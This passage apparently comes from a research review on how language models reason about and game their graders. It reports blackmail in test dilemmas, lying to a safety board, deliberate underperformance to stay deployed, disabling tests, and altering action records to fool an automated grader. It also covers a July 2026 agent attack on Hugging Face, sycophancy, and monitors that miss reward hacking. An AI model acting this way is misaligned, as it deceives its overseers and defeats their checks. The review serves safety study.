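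When they pushed towards automated grading, the model became more willing to kill a man in a fictional scenario, and it sought more power and killed more in text-based adventure games. It also gave more answers it knew to be false on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions. In some cases it had worked out the correct answer, then reasoned that trivia tests often count the misconception as right. When they pushed towards human grading, it was more likely to play fairly against a chess program it could have beaten by replacing the game files.

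In the adventure games, however, the model deceived and manipulated more when the experimenters pushed it towards human grading. In less certain early results, it also flattered users more and exploited impossible programming tests more often, though it usually explained openly what it had done.

The reasoning about trivia looks like an attempt to satisfy a presumed grader. The killing is harder to explain this way, since it isn't clear why a grading script would reward it. The experimenters suspect that different contexts call up different characters, a hypothesis they had set out in *RL creates split personas*. On this view, reinforcement learning teaches a model to adopt whichever character is most likely to earn reward in each context, and signs of automatic grading bring out a ruthless one. A reader offered the simpler explanation that automatic grading suggests a game with nothing real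 at stake.

Another reader noticed that the paired prompts differed both in who did the grading and in whether the standard was exact correctness or overall quality. This reader built a separate direction for each difference, removed what the two directions had in common, and compared them with a random direction of the same strength. Each cell in the table gives the figure for a gentle push towards the human or "quality" side, followed by the figure for an equal push towards the automated or "correctness" side. The last column measures how far answers are tailored to a stated grading rule at the expense of general quality.

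| Direction | Kills | Leaks secrets | Chases the grading rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54% / 88% | 72% / 88% | 13 / 23 |
| Machine or human only | 72% / 72% | 72% / 72% | 12 / 23 |
| Correctness or quality only | 56% / 78% | 50% / 92% | 18 / 15 |
| Random | 66% / 72% | 78% / 62% | 18 / 17 |

Expecting a machine grader seems to lead to chasing grading rules, while expecting a strict right-or-wrong standard seems to lead to the harmful acts. But the random direction changed the leaking rate by 16 points, as much as the original did, and by 46 points when the push was three times as strong. The results on killing and leaking are therefore much less secure than those on grading rules, where the random direction had almost no effect.

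This experiment shows that a model's internal representation of how it will be graded can affect its behaviour. The experiment never specifies what the grader wants, so it can't show that the model is trying to provide it. One of the experimenters guessed that the effects come almost entirely from bad habits triggered by certain contexts, with little thought about graders. Critics replied that a model this small may not understand its situation well enough for the results to be much evidence about frontier models, where it is disputed how much behaviour comes from habit and how much from deliberately pursuing what the grader wants.

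### Approval as an end or as a means

A large gap in the grader's favour doesn't show why a model follows the grader. The model may have approval as its goal, or it may have a different goal and seek approval to avoid being retrained or losing the chance to pursue that goal later. While a grader is evaluating them, both kinds of model respond to its preferences in the same way. The second kind is closer to a value-holder with the wrong values than to a grader-optimiser, because it uses approval to protect those values.

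The difference between seeking approval for its own sake and seeking it as a means to another goal matters most when graders lose their power over the model. In the first case, the model would still seek approval and might try to take over the process that awards it. In the second, it would no longer have a reason to behave well.

In *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, the researchers behind the o3 experiments accept that all their results fit both explanations and propose a way to tell them apart. An experimenter would change what a model believes about the consequences of pleasing the grader, rather than what it believes the grader rewards. One copy could learn that graders control whether it can achieve its long-term goals, and another that they do not. If the second copy stopped trying to please the grader, the original model probably wanted approval as a means to its long-term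 goals.

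## Experiments that try to instil values through training

Shah asked how anyone would get a system that holds values. AI companies are now trying to make one by training a language model. They want a model that refuses to deceive people because it cares about not deceiving them, and they worry about getting one that avoids deception only where that scores well. A company can't tell from a good training score which of the two it has made.

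### How a held value would show itself

Suppose a model kept all its promises during training. The table gives four possible reasons, and the behaviour we would expect under each once the model's beliefs about the grader change.

| Why it kept its promises | Believes nobody is grading | Believes the grader rewards breaking them |
|---|---|---|
| It values honesty | Keeps them | Keeps them |
| It wants the grader's approval | Has no reason to keep them | Breaks them |
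| It wants approval as a means to another goal | Does whatever serves that goal | Breaks them |
| It has a habit tied to familiar situations | Keeps them if the situation is familiar | Keeps them if the situation is familiar |

Behaviour is therefore good evidence of a held value if it persists when the model believes that no grader is present, or that the grader rewards the opposite. The late o3 checkpoint failed the second test because it kept or broke its promise depending on what it believed the grader rewarded.

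A model that has only learned a habit can pass both tests, so we need a third that puts it in surroundings unlike anything in training. Even a model that passes all three may have the wrong value. For example, a child who has learned almost the intended value, and who loves hard courses but fails them, would pass easily.

### Training on the test and training on advice

The most detailed attempt to instil values comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It had earlier tested models from several companies in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model that handles a company's email learns that the man about to wipe it is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose him. In two similar tests, models could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would stop such behaviour and also improve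 how models act in other situations.

They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of very similar dilemmas, in all of which the assistant declined to misbehave. This helped surprisingly little. They then had the model write its responses under an extra instruction, for example to think carefully about ethics and to leave final decisions to people, and they deleted the instruction before training. The assistant still declined, but now it explained why. Finally, they tried a different kind of data, in which a *user* faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to cut off more customers without human approval. The average rates of misbehaviour on the three tests were:

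| Training data | Size in tokens (word pieces) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Test-like dilemmas, assistant declines | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like dilemmas, assistant declines and gives ethical reasons | 29 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two rows look equally good, but Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit that covered many other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit, and the model trained on advice did best. The same pattern appears in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like dilemmas. It almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

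Kutasov and colleagues trace the original failure to a gap in Claude's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. When Claude had tools and a task, it seems to have treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories do. It behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on thousands of similar dilemmas fills only a small part of that gap, because a model can fit them all by learning to leave a conveniently placed secret alone, and that rule doesn't help it with a different task, such as advising a power company.

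They conclude that teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour works better than showing it the behaviour. The drop from 15% to 3% supports this, because the assistant made the same choice in both datasets. But the larger set of test-like dilemmas also contained ethical reasons, and the advice data still did better on the audit, so variety, or distance from the test, may matter as much as reasons. The quality of the answers certainly mattered. In the last step of making the advice data, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's *constitution* more closely, and without this step misbehaviour was 19% instead of 1%.

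### Documents about good character

*Claude's new constitution* describes the constitution as a long document that explains the values Anthropic would like Claude to have and the reasons for them. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on invented documents that discuss the constitution, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and on fictional stories about AIs that behave admirably, many of them in everyday situations such as a difficult conversation. Training on a large set of these documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories was aimed at blackmail. The improvement persisted through a later round of reinforcement learning on tasks that reward harmless behaviour.

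Højmark and colleagues used the same technique to tell models what a grader rewards, which makes the result hard to interpret. A document describing how Anthropic wants Claude to behave is also good evidence of what Anthropic's graders will reward, so a model that only maximises its score could behave better after reading it. This explanation applies less to the stories, because a story about a kind AI needn't mention anyone's preferences or training. Kutasov and colleagues found that adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents cut misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3.

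They also checked whether the models had merely memorised the constitution. Models that recalled it better also blackmailed less, which suggests that the content had some effect on behaviour. But the models, even Claude Opus 4.5, gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, so a model can evidently know which values Claude is supposed to have without fully holding them.

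Kutasov and colleagues also do not believe that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit its graders if the training tasks reward exploitation. Owain Evans, who studies how narrow training changes a model's character, has suggested a possible explanation. According to Qureshi's summary of an interview with him, Evans guesses that models mostly act through characters such as the helpful assistant, but that a drive for reward may not be fully part of that character. If so, a company could improve the character without removing the drive.

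### How far good behaviour carries over

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a less encouraging experiment. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, another on 230,000 about AIs that behave badly, and a third on neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

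On multiple-choice questions that closely resembled the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order. On more realistic chat tests, the two copies trained on documents scored about the same, and at least as well as the third. On one test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing, the copy trained on documents about bad AIs behaved better than the one trained on documents about good AIs. In tests where the models acted as agents, they did not differ significantly overall.

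One possible explanation is that any documents about alignment make the subject more prominent to the model, however the AIs in them behave. The researchers add that the documents may have made the models better at noticing tests, but they didn't check this.

The two companies' results don't directly contradict each other. Anthropic's documents described a particular character with a name and detailed values, and the later training rewarded behaviour that fitted that character. OpenAI's documents described various AIs choosing well or badly, and the later training had nothing to do with character. OpenAI's documents also gave each AI's reasons for rejecting the alternative, so a lack of reasons can't explain the difference in results.

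Seven months after Anthropic's result, Jack Lindsey of its interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey added that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is the judgement of someone who sees a lot of training, not an experimental result. It is compatible with *Teaching Claude Why*, which found a few methods that generalised and several that didn't.

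Training directly against tests doesn't always fail, however. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods for ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. The agents tried to improve a model's scores on several public tests at once while preserving its general ability. Their best methods also reduced the faults on a test the agents hadn't used and in multi-turn audits, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Perhaps a narrow trick is less likely to succeed on several different tests than on one family of similar dilemmas.

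### Honest answers that taught a model to cheat

In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) set out to show that training can reinforce bad behaviour even when the grader never makes a mistake. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems that each came with several test cases, one of them wrong. A model can pass the wrong test only by cheating, by writing special code for that one input.

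Researchers instructed a model to pass the tests at any cost, and it cheated in 28% of its answers. They then generated ten answers to each problem, selected honest ones, and checked these again with a language-model judge and by hand. This left 146 examples of honest solutions. They trained one copy of the model on these examples with the original instruction in the prompt, and another with the instruction removed.

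The first copy cheated less than before, but the second cheated more than the original model on new problems of the same kind, even though it was trained only on honest solutions.

The explanation lies in the reasoning that the model wrote before each solution. In one example, the model notices that a test wrongly gives 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. It considers adding code to satisfy the test, then writes an ordinary, correct function. Half of the training examples mention the tests, and 32% state an intention to pass them. When the prompt includes the instruction, such thoughts are expected, so the model learns little from them. Without the instruction they are surprising, so training makes them more likely to occur unprompted. Once the model is thinking about how to pass the tests, it sometimes cheats.

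The same examples increased cheating in GPT-4o. They reduced it in GPT-4.1, which already cheated a lot, but by less than when the instruction stayed in. A reader suggested that the training teaches the model to consider cheating but also gives it examples of deciding against it, and that the second effect is stronger in a model that already considers cheating most of the time.

Turner, who had suggested the experiment, took it as support for his view that reward strengthens whatever computation came before it. Another reader thought this went too far, since the model was trained directly on the suspicious reasoning and unsurprisingly learned to reason that way. Turner's claim is about computations inside the network, but training only has to make the rewarded text more likely, and it might do so through different computations from those that first produced the text. Training on the solutions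 alone would have helped to separate these claims, but Azarbal and colleagues hadn't tried it. They also said that this mechanism is almost certainly not why today's leading models exploit their graders.

The experiment still matters for anyone who hopes to instil a value by rewarding good outcomes. Two pupils can hand in the same honest homework, one after thinking about the subject and the other after wondering whether the teacher would notice a copied answer. A grader who reads only the homework rewards both ways of thinking equally.

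Better labels are still worthwhile, because bad examples also do harm. Wang (2026) describes Countdown-Code, a small environment in which models can either solve an arithmetic puzzle or tamper with the program that checks it. Wang finds that models learn to tamper when even a small share of their training data contains this kind of cheating.

### From exploiting graders to wider misconduct

When a grader does reward cheating, the model can also start to misbehave well outside the task. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues described a related effect called *emergent misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user, and the model then gave harmful or malicious answers to about 20% of questions unrelated to code.

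Later that year, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar effect from reward alone. They gave a model information about ways to exploit graders, then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training, where those exploits worked. The model learned to use the exploits and also began to fake good behaviour, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage work, none of which the coding tasks had rewarded.

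Researchers first tried to repair the model with ordinary safety training on chats. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), this removed the misbehaviour on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent.

MacDiarmid and colleagues got better results by telling the model during training that exploiting the grader was allowed, which reduced the wider misconduct by 75–90%. They explained that a model has learned from human writing that cheats tend to be bad in other ways too, so training it to cheat makes it behave more like a bad character overall. If the instructions permit the exploit, using it is no longer a sign of bad character. The method is called *inoculation prompting*, and Anthropic has begun to use it in training Claude. The model still learns to exploit the grader, and the method is meant only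 to prevent this from leading to other misconduct.

A related method reverses the perfect-labels experiment. In *recontextualisation*, as Azarbal defines it, the model writes its answers under an instruction that discourages misbehaviour, and then trains on them as if the instruction had been more permissive. All three experiments depend on a difference between what the model did and what its instructions would lead one to expect:

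| Method | Instruction while the model writes | Instruction during training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect labels | Pass the tests at any cost | None | More cheating, from honest examples |
| Inoculation prompting | Exploits are allowed | Exploits are allowed | Less wider misconduct, from dishonest examples |
| Recontextualisation | Don't misbehave | Misbehaviour is tolerated | More resistance to misbehaviour |

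Kutasov and colleagues similarly found that the model's misbehaviour fell further when they put an instruction to be ruthless before well-behaved responses during training.

### Misconduct that waits for a cue

Inoculation ties the bad behaviour to an instruction, so the behaviour may return when the model sees something similar. To look for such cues, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The trained model behaved well without an instruction but misbehaved when told that it was "a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same instruction did not make the original model misbehave.

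In a more extreme case, the researchers used a set of harmless personal answers that together match Hitler's biography. A model trained on these called itself Hitler in 31% of its replies when a question used a certain format. They inoculated other copies with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Nine out of ten copies then almost never named Hitler without the instruction but did so nearly every time with it. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often brought the persona back. With a different inoculating instruction, the persona returned only under very similar wording, so a developer can't easily predict which other instructions will trigger it.

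More familiar remedies also left hidden triggers for misbehaviour. GPT-4o trained on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% good conversations misbehaved less than 0.4% of the time on ordinary questions, but 22.3% of the time when the researchers asked it to write its answers inside Python code.

These experiments used ready-made examples, whereas MacDiarmid and colleagues let the model learn from its own attempts and reason as it went. Both differences seem to reduce misbehaviour. When GPT-4.1 trained on false trivia answers it had written itself, repeating the inoculating instruction produced misbehaviour in 11.6% of answers, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training answers. For DeepSeek-V3.1, adding written reasoning to the training examples lowered the rate from 6.3% to 3.1%. Dubiński and colleagues didn't test full reinforcement learning, and MacDiarmid and colleagues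 measured the 75–90% reduction without the inoculating instruction in the prompt, so it is still unclear how much misconduct a cue would bring back in a model like Claude.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) later tried to contain the problem by using an invented word as the cue, which no user would type by accident. The bad behaviour still appeared under other prompts, often ones that used ordinary English synonyms or negated the original instruction. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a way to predict when this will happen. The closer a prompt brings the model's internal state to its state under the inoculating instruction, the more strongly the behaviour returns. This similarity between internal states predicts the effect better than similarity in wording does.

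Good training data can produce the same pattern. *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors* trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film. When the model was told that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it adopted the murderous goals of that film's Terminator, even though it had never been trained on them.

These results fit Turner's view that values are dispositions active only in some situations. He gives the example of a man who is kind everywhere except in one holiday home. The man can avoid that home only if he knows which one it is. Similarly, developers can't keep a model away from a cue they don't know, and nothing in these experiments suggests that the model can identify the cue either.

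### What the tests leave open

The cue experiments and the audit in *Teaching Claude Why* are demanding versions of the third test for a held value, because they measure whether good behaviour survives a change of surroundings. None of these studies ran the second test, in which the model believes that the grader wants the opposite. The blackmail scenario may not count as a version of the first test, even though the model appears to be alone with a company's email. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that Claude treats the scenario as a story, and if so, it may not believe that it is unobserved.

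The missing experiment looks feasible. Researchers could make two copies of the model trained on advice and use the method of opposing beliefs to teach one that graders reward restraint and the other that they reward reaching the goal by any means. If both copies blackmailed about 1% of the time, approval-seeking would be a poor explanation for the improvement. If the second copy went back to blackmail, the training on advice would have taught it mainly to seek graders' approval.

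Every success reported here was also scored by another evaluator. Dubiński and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge answers. Azarbal and colleagues found by hand two or three cheating solutions that their judge had missed. Kutasov and colleagues got worse results when they selected training examples with the preference model used to train Claude than when they used a separately instructed judge, apparently because the preference model had not learned what good behaviour looks like in such dilemmas.

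Such errors matter less for some questions than for others. A judge can easily recognise an email that threatens to expose an affair, but it is much harder to tell whether advice shows real concern for the person who asked. The models were also not trained against the audit, so they could not have learned its particular weaknesses.

The researchers did use their tests to choose between training methods, though. Kutasov and colleagues describe trying many variants of their data as one of the most important parts of the work, and Chen and colleagues' agents repeatedly adjusted their methods to raise test scores. Picking the best of many methods by an imperfect score risks the optimiser's curse, in which the chosen method's score tends to overstate how good it is. The results on tests that played no part in the selection are therefore the most trustworthy.

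## Records from the training and use of frontier models

Some experiments teach a model what its grader rewards, so they cannot show whether it would reason about graders without being taught. Companies' records of ordinary training and use can show whether models do this, and whether it affects their behaviour.

### Metagaming in o3's training

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) uses "metagaming" to mean a model's reasoning about its grading or oversight. This is similar to metagaming in tabletop games, where players choose a move using knowledge that their characters don't have. The paper studied o3 during its capability training, before any safety training.

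In one test, the model privately fills in a survey about upgrades it might receive. It must then give a copy to a safety board, which will refuse the upgrades if the answers seem too power-seeking. A late checkpoint reasoned that it could lie because the board couldn't check the copy against the original. It then considered that a hidden evaluation might compare the two versions and penalise a change, although there was no mention of such an evaluation in the task.

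A model can metagame without deciding whether it is in training, in a test or in real use, and its guesses about the grader can be wrong. In another test, the checkpoint referred to its situation as both "the evaluation" and "the training environment". By the end of this training, Schoen and Nitishinskaya often found it hard to tell whether the model thought it was in a test.

A language model read o3's reasoning and flagged metagaming. The share it flagged rose during training, both on alignment tests and on hard engineering tasks. On the alignment tests, the share of answers in which o3 wrote that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although its training had included no such tests. This share stayed at zero on the engineering tasks, so o3 hadn't started to call everything an alignment test. It also didn't get significantly better at telling tests from real use when asked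 afterwards, so it seems only to have become more inclined to think about testing.

Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise. In a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming increased steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

A more informative comparison used two versions of a question-and-answer test, both with prompts telling o3 that it was being evaluated. In one version, a score *above* a certain threshold would block the model's deployment, and in the other a score *below* it would. Reasoning about the evaluation increased significantly over training only in the first version, where o3 had a reason to do badly on purpose. A general habit of remarking on tests would have led to an increase in both versions, but a habit triggered by conflicts of interest could still explain the difference.

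The model also increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whoever might be checking its work. A monitor that looks for the word "grader" would therefore miss some metagaming. Schoen and Nitishinskaya noticed the change only after reading many transcripts by hand.

More metagaming did not consistently make o3 behave better or worse. In the survey test, the rate of misaligned actions rose and fell during training but ended near where it began. Successful exploits remained very rare in the training tasks, so o3 probably did not pick up metagaming mainly because cheating paid off. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suspect that thinking about how a task is scored is broadly useful for getting a high reward.

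### What safety training removed

The o3 that the public used had also been through safety training. The table compares it with the late checkpoint on three tests:

| Test | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, released o3 | Misaligned actions, late checkpoint | Misaligned actions, released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | – | – |
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
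| Questions where a high score blocks deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

On the coding task, metagaming hardly fell. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that a model can get through safety training by slightly adjusting its idea of what is rewarded, without starting to care about what its developers intend.

The last row is unusual because both rates went up. The released model sometimes underperformed deliberately, at least partly because of what a high score would mean for its deployment. If it had been aiming only for correct answers, it would have answered the questions properly. It may have been aiming to be deployed, or it may have treated staying under the threshold as the real test.

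Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether metagaming fell because safety training taught o3 to act well for good reasons or because it taught o3 not to write down its thoughts about graders. The log test's apparent success is consistent with both explanations.

Penalising what a model writes about graders could make the second outcome more likely. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that training against a model's written reasoning may only make the model better at avoiding detection. This can happen without any intent to hide, because a penalty on certain words makes the model use them less often, whatever its reason for using them.

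Metagaming was rare in everyday use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed it by hand in about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. For ChatGPT, the figure was about 0.03% of the model's turns. The two rates aren't comparable, and they are even harder to compare with the test results, because the tests put a model under pressure and give it something to gain from dishonesty, whereas most users ask for ordinary help. The low rates may mean that models think about graders less when nobody is grading them, or only that few users' requests give them reason to think about graders.

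### Graders that models don't mention

Models also leave things out of their written reasoning when nobody has penalised that reasoning. In its survey *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, cites a finding by Thaman that 72% of reward-hacking episodes contain an explicit written rationale, leaving 28% without one.

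Anthropic has therefore also examined its models' internals. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the report published with that model, begins with the model's written reasoning. Early in training, Opus 4.8 was using ordinary office software, with no clear sign that it was being graded. In one task, it had to schedule a social media post and considered whether a grader would check the stored text for a hashtag. In another, the user asked for a lesson to go live on a date that had already passed. The model speculated that the grader's clock might be set to an earlier date, and did not ask the user about the problem.

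Anthropic found this concerning because the model seemed to put looking successful ahead of being successful. It saw no clear cases in the finished model, which also made fewer misleading claims about its work than earlier models. So a model can reason about a grader at one stage of training and still become more honest overall.

To find cases where the model was aware of a grader but didn't write about it, Anthropic used a *natural language autoencoder*, a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions. The researchers translated the activity at 50 random points in each of tens of thousands of training episodes, and a Claude model then judged whether the descriptions referred to a grader. About 5% of episodes showed awareness of a grader that the prompt hadn't mentioned and the model never wrote about. In 0.5% of all episodes, including some whose prompts did mention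 grading, the model seemed to be adapting its behaviour to game the grader.

These rates depend heavily on how accurate the translations are. Suppose the tool wrongly mentions a grader at one point in every thousand, and a single mention is enough to count an episode. With 50 points per episode, the share of episodes flagged by mistake would be

$$1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 4.9\%$$

That would explain the whole result. The true rate could also be higher than 5%, because 50 points are a small part of a long episode. Anthropic had some evidence from other early experiments that the tool wasn't just inventing graders, but it didn't trust the exact rates.

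Two weeks later, Anthropic published stronger evidence in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. The researchers divided coding tasks by how easily a model could exploit the graders. In the riskier group, the graders were language models judging behaviour. Awareness of a grader was much more common in that group, and nearly all the apparent attempts to game one occurred there, a pattern that random translation errors wouldn't produce.

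The researchers also checked the translations by recording how the model's internal state changed when a phrase about writing code also mentioned training and grading. In episodes that the first tool had flagged, the model's state was closer to this "graded" state. Both methods showed more awareness of grading in the riskier tasks. This awareness increased during training, though most of it was only a passive belief that a grader existed.

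The researchers then tested whether grader awareness affected behaviour by pushing the model's internal state away from it during the riskier coding tasks. The model became less likely to flag minor decisions as judgement calls, advertise its own good conduct, or announce that it had followed the user's instructions. Its reward for behaviour also fell. The code changed much less than the way the model presented it, and the researchers saw no sharp increase in misaligned behaviour.

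Thinking about a grader seems to cause some of the habits that graders reward, but it is not their only cause. When Anthropic rewrote training prompts to look more like real use, these habits became less common even though the model's awareness of graders fell only modestly. That awareness was low in records of real use inside the company. All of these measurements come from a different version of the model than the one Anthropic released, and the two may have behaved differently.

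Anthropic didn't test whether pushing the model *towards* grader awareness would make it behave worse. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* reports a similar experiment on a much smaller model. The steering changed that model's behaviour in several safety tests, but the experimenters weren't sure how to interpret the changes.

An outside critique, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card*, points out that most of the evaluators in that assessment belong to the same family as the model they evaluate. Any agreement between them may reflect shared assumptions. The same problem applies to the judge that decides which internal descriptions count as awareness of a grader, because it is also a Claude model.

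### What the agents wanted in July 2026

These records mostly show models thinking about graders while doing ordinary work. In July 2026, however, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The test used ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks in which an agent has to obtain a secret string by exploiting a particular weakness in a program. Many agents in the test had accidentally received impossible tasks.

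Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined why in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work at METR, which tests frontier models, and the third works at Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and had access to more than a thousand transcripts.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents' main motive for the attack seems to have been to get information about how the scorer worked. The agents hardly needed to steal the answers, since within hours some had worked out how to produce the secret string for any of the tasks. However, they believed that the scorer would also read a record of their actions and reject a string they had obtained in the wrong way.

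The scorer didn't actually check how an agent had obtained its string, so the agents were trying to satisfy a requirement that existed only in their idea of the scorer. This is hard to explain as a fixed habit, because no earlier reward could have taught them the details of a check they had just imagined. They formed a theory of the scorer, looked for evidence about it, and tried other approaches when one failed.

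The agents' idea of the grader was also incomplete. At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' data showed a clear interest in altering the record of their actions. In every case the investigators saw, the aim was to fool the automated grader rather than people. The agents didn't seem interested in altering their written reasoning, even though a grader with access to the full record could have read their plans there.

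A desire for a high score doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, to collect information for the others. One agent tried to recruit another by arguing that the recruit had already spoiled its own chances, so it had no score to lose, and its help could save hundreds of others. An agent that cared only about its own score would have no reason to find that persuasive. The investigators also found that agents joined the attack partly because they were generally inclined to help their peers, even though they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

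### Flattery in GPT-4o

An evaluator can also change a model's behaviour even if the model does not reason about evaluators. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI said in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to an accurate one. OpenAI believed that the new signal and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check, so the incident doesn't show how much the ratings alone contributed.

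The update had passed OpenAI's usual tests, and the small number of users who tried it first seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery at that stage of a release. The early users' approval was little reassurance, because a model trained on users' approval can be expected to please them.

Training makes flattery more common whenever flattering answers earn thumbs-up ratings, so this account does not require GPT-4o to have wanted approval. The same mechanism could produce many of the habits people dislike in newer models.

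### Habits or pursuit of reward

Researchers disagree about how often today's models work out what a grader wants and how often they just repeat what graders used to reward. Those who emphasise working out what the grader wants can point to the July incident and to the o3 checkpoint that kept or broke its promises depending on what it believed the grader rewarded. Others think most of the bad behaviour people meet in everyday use consists of fixed habits left over from training.

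These explanations lead to different predictions about how a model responds to new information. Suppose training has rewarded a model for telling users how honest it is being. If the model does this to please people, it should stop once a user says it is irritating, whereas if it is just a habit, it will carry on. Some users of Claude Fable 5 report that when they tell the model its style annoys them, it agrees, accurately explains why the style is annoying, and then keeps writing the same way.

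This is decent evidence that the model isn't adapting its behaviour to please the user, but weaker evidence that it isn't trying to please a grader. If Fable expects a crude grader that gives points for claims of honesty, it should keep making those claims however the user feels. In Anthropic's steering experiments, suppressing the model's internal representation of a grader made its habits less common, which suggests that they depend partly on that representation. But we would expect the same result whether the model is trying to please a grader or the representation merely triggers the habits.

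The models' usefulness is the stronger argument for habits. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, cheated so much on one of METR's main tests that METR could not give it a meaningful score. If Sol treated every request as a test to beat, it would be nearly useless. Yet some programmers get good advice from it in daily discussions of software design, which have no answer key, and they don't see it looking for one.

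People who make this argument generally accept that models pursue reward flexibly in tasks that look graded, but deny that they do so everywhere. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* supports a split of this kind. It describes in more detail the reward-seeking model that Anthropic made by training on real exploits from 80 environments it knew to be exploitable. In simulated tests, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade monitoring. It seemed to seek reward only within the current episode, and it otherwise remained aligned. The researchers found no evidence of self-preservation or of sabotage of research. But they had deliberately chosen exploitable environments, so the result doesn't show how strong the split is in released models.

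Good behaviour in everyday use could also be a way of pursuing reward, which is a less reassuring explanation. Companies probably also train models on open-ended work, with other models grading it against long lists of criteria. A model can't easily guess all of those criteria, so the best way to score well may be to do what the user wants. Sol's good advice on software design could be an example. The programmer who receives it can't tell, because an adviser who wants to help would give the same advice as one who wants a high mark from a good judge.

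Bad behaviour in everyday use is just as hard to interpret. One developer left a model running until several hundred tests passed, and it reported success. The model had disabled 15 of the tests and hard-coded the expected answers for another 10. This looks like pursuit of a score, but the task was also difficult and the model had worked unchecked for hours. Some people think models cheat mainly when they run out of honest options. Users who supervise a model closely tend to report fewer such problems, perhaps because they correct it early or give it easier work.

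More records of the same kind won't distinguish between these explanations, because tasks that look graded also tend to be long, difficult and unsupervised. Reading the model's reasoning helps only if the model writes down what influenced its behaviour, and Anthropic's internal measurements suggest that it often doesn't. Even a perfect record of what a model did can't show what it would have done if it had believed something different about its grader.

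The line between a habit and the pursuit of reward may also not be sharp. A habit that responds to one cue is easy to recognise. If training keeps adding cues, each with its own response, the model's behaviour will look more and more like reasoning about a grader. Observers can tell the two apart only in situations that none of those cues fit, and they rarely know enough about a company's training to identify those situations.

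The July incident comes closest, since the agents responded to a check that they had only imagined. But even there, the tasks were obviously tests, many of them were impossible, and the agents worked for days with little human supervision. The records show that these agents could pursue a grader's approval flexibly, but because those conditions occurred together, they don't show which of them led the agents to do it.

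## How to specify and use an evaluator

Every learned evaluator makes errors, and how engineers use it determines which errors do harm. For example, a reward model might give the highest score to a kind of worthless answer that the language model writes once in 100,000 attempts.

If engineers use the reward model to pick the best of sixteen answers, this kind of worthless answer turns up in about one request in 6,000. If they use it as a training signal and sample 300,000 answers, the language model has a 95% chance of producing at least one such answer, and training can then make them more common. If an agent tries to maximise the score and can work out the flaw, it will write such an answer deliberately, however rarely one comes up by chance.

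| Use | Errors that matter | How to look for them |
|---|---|---|
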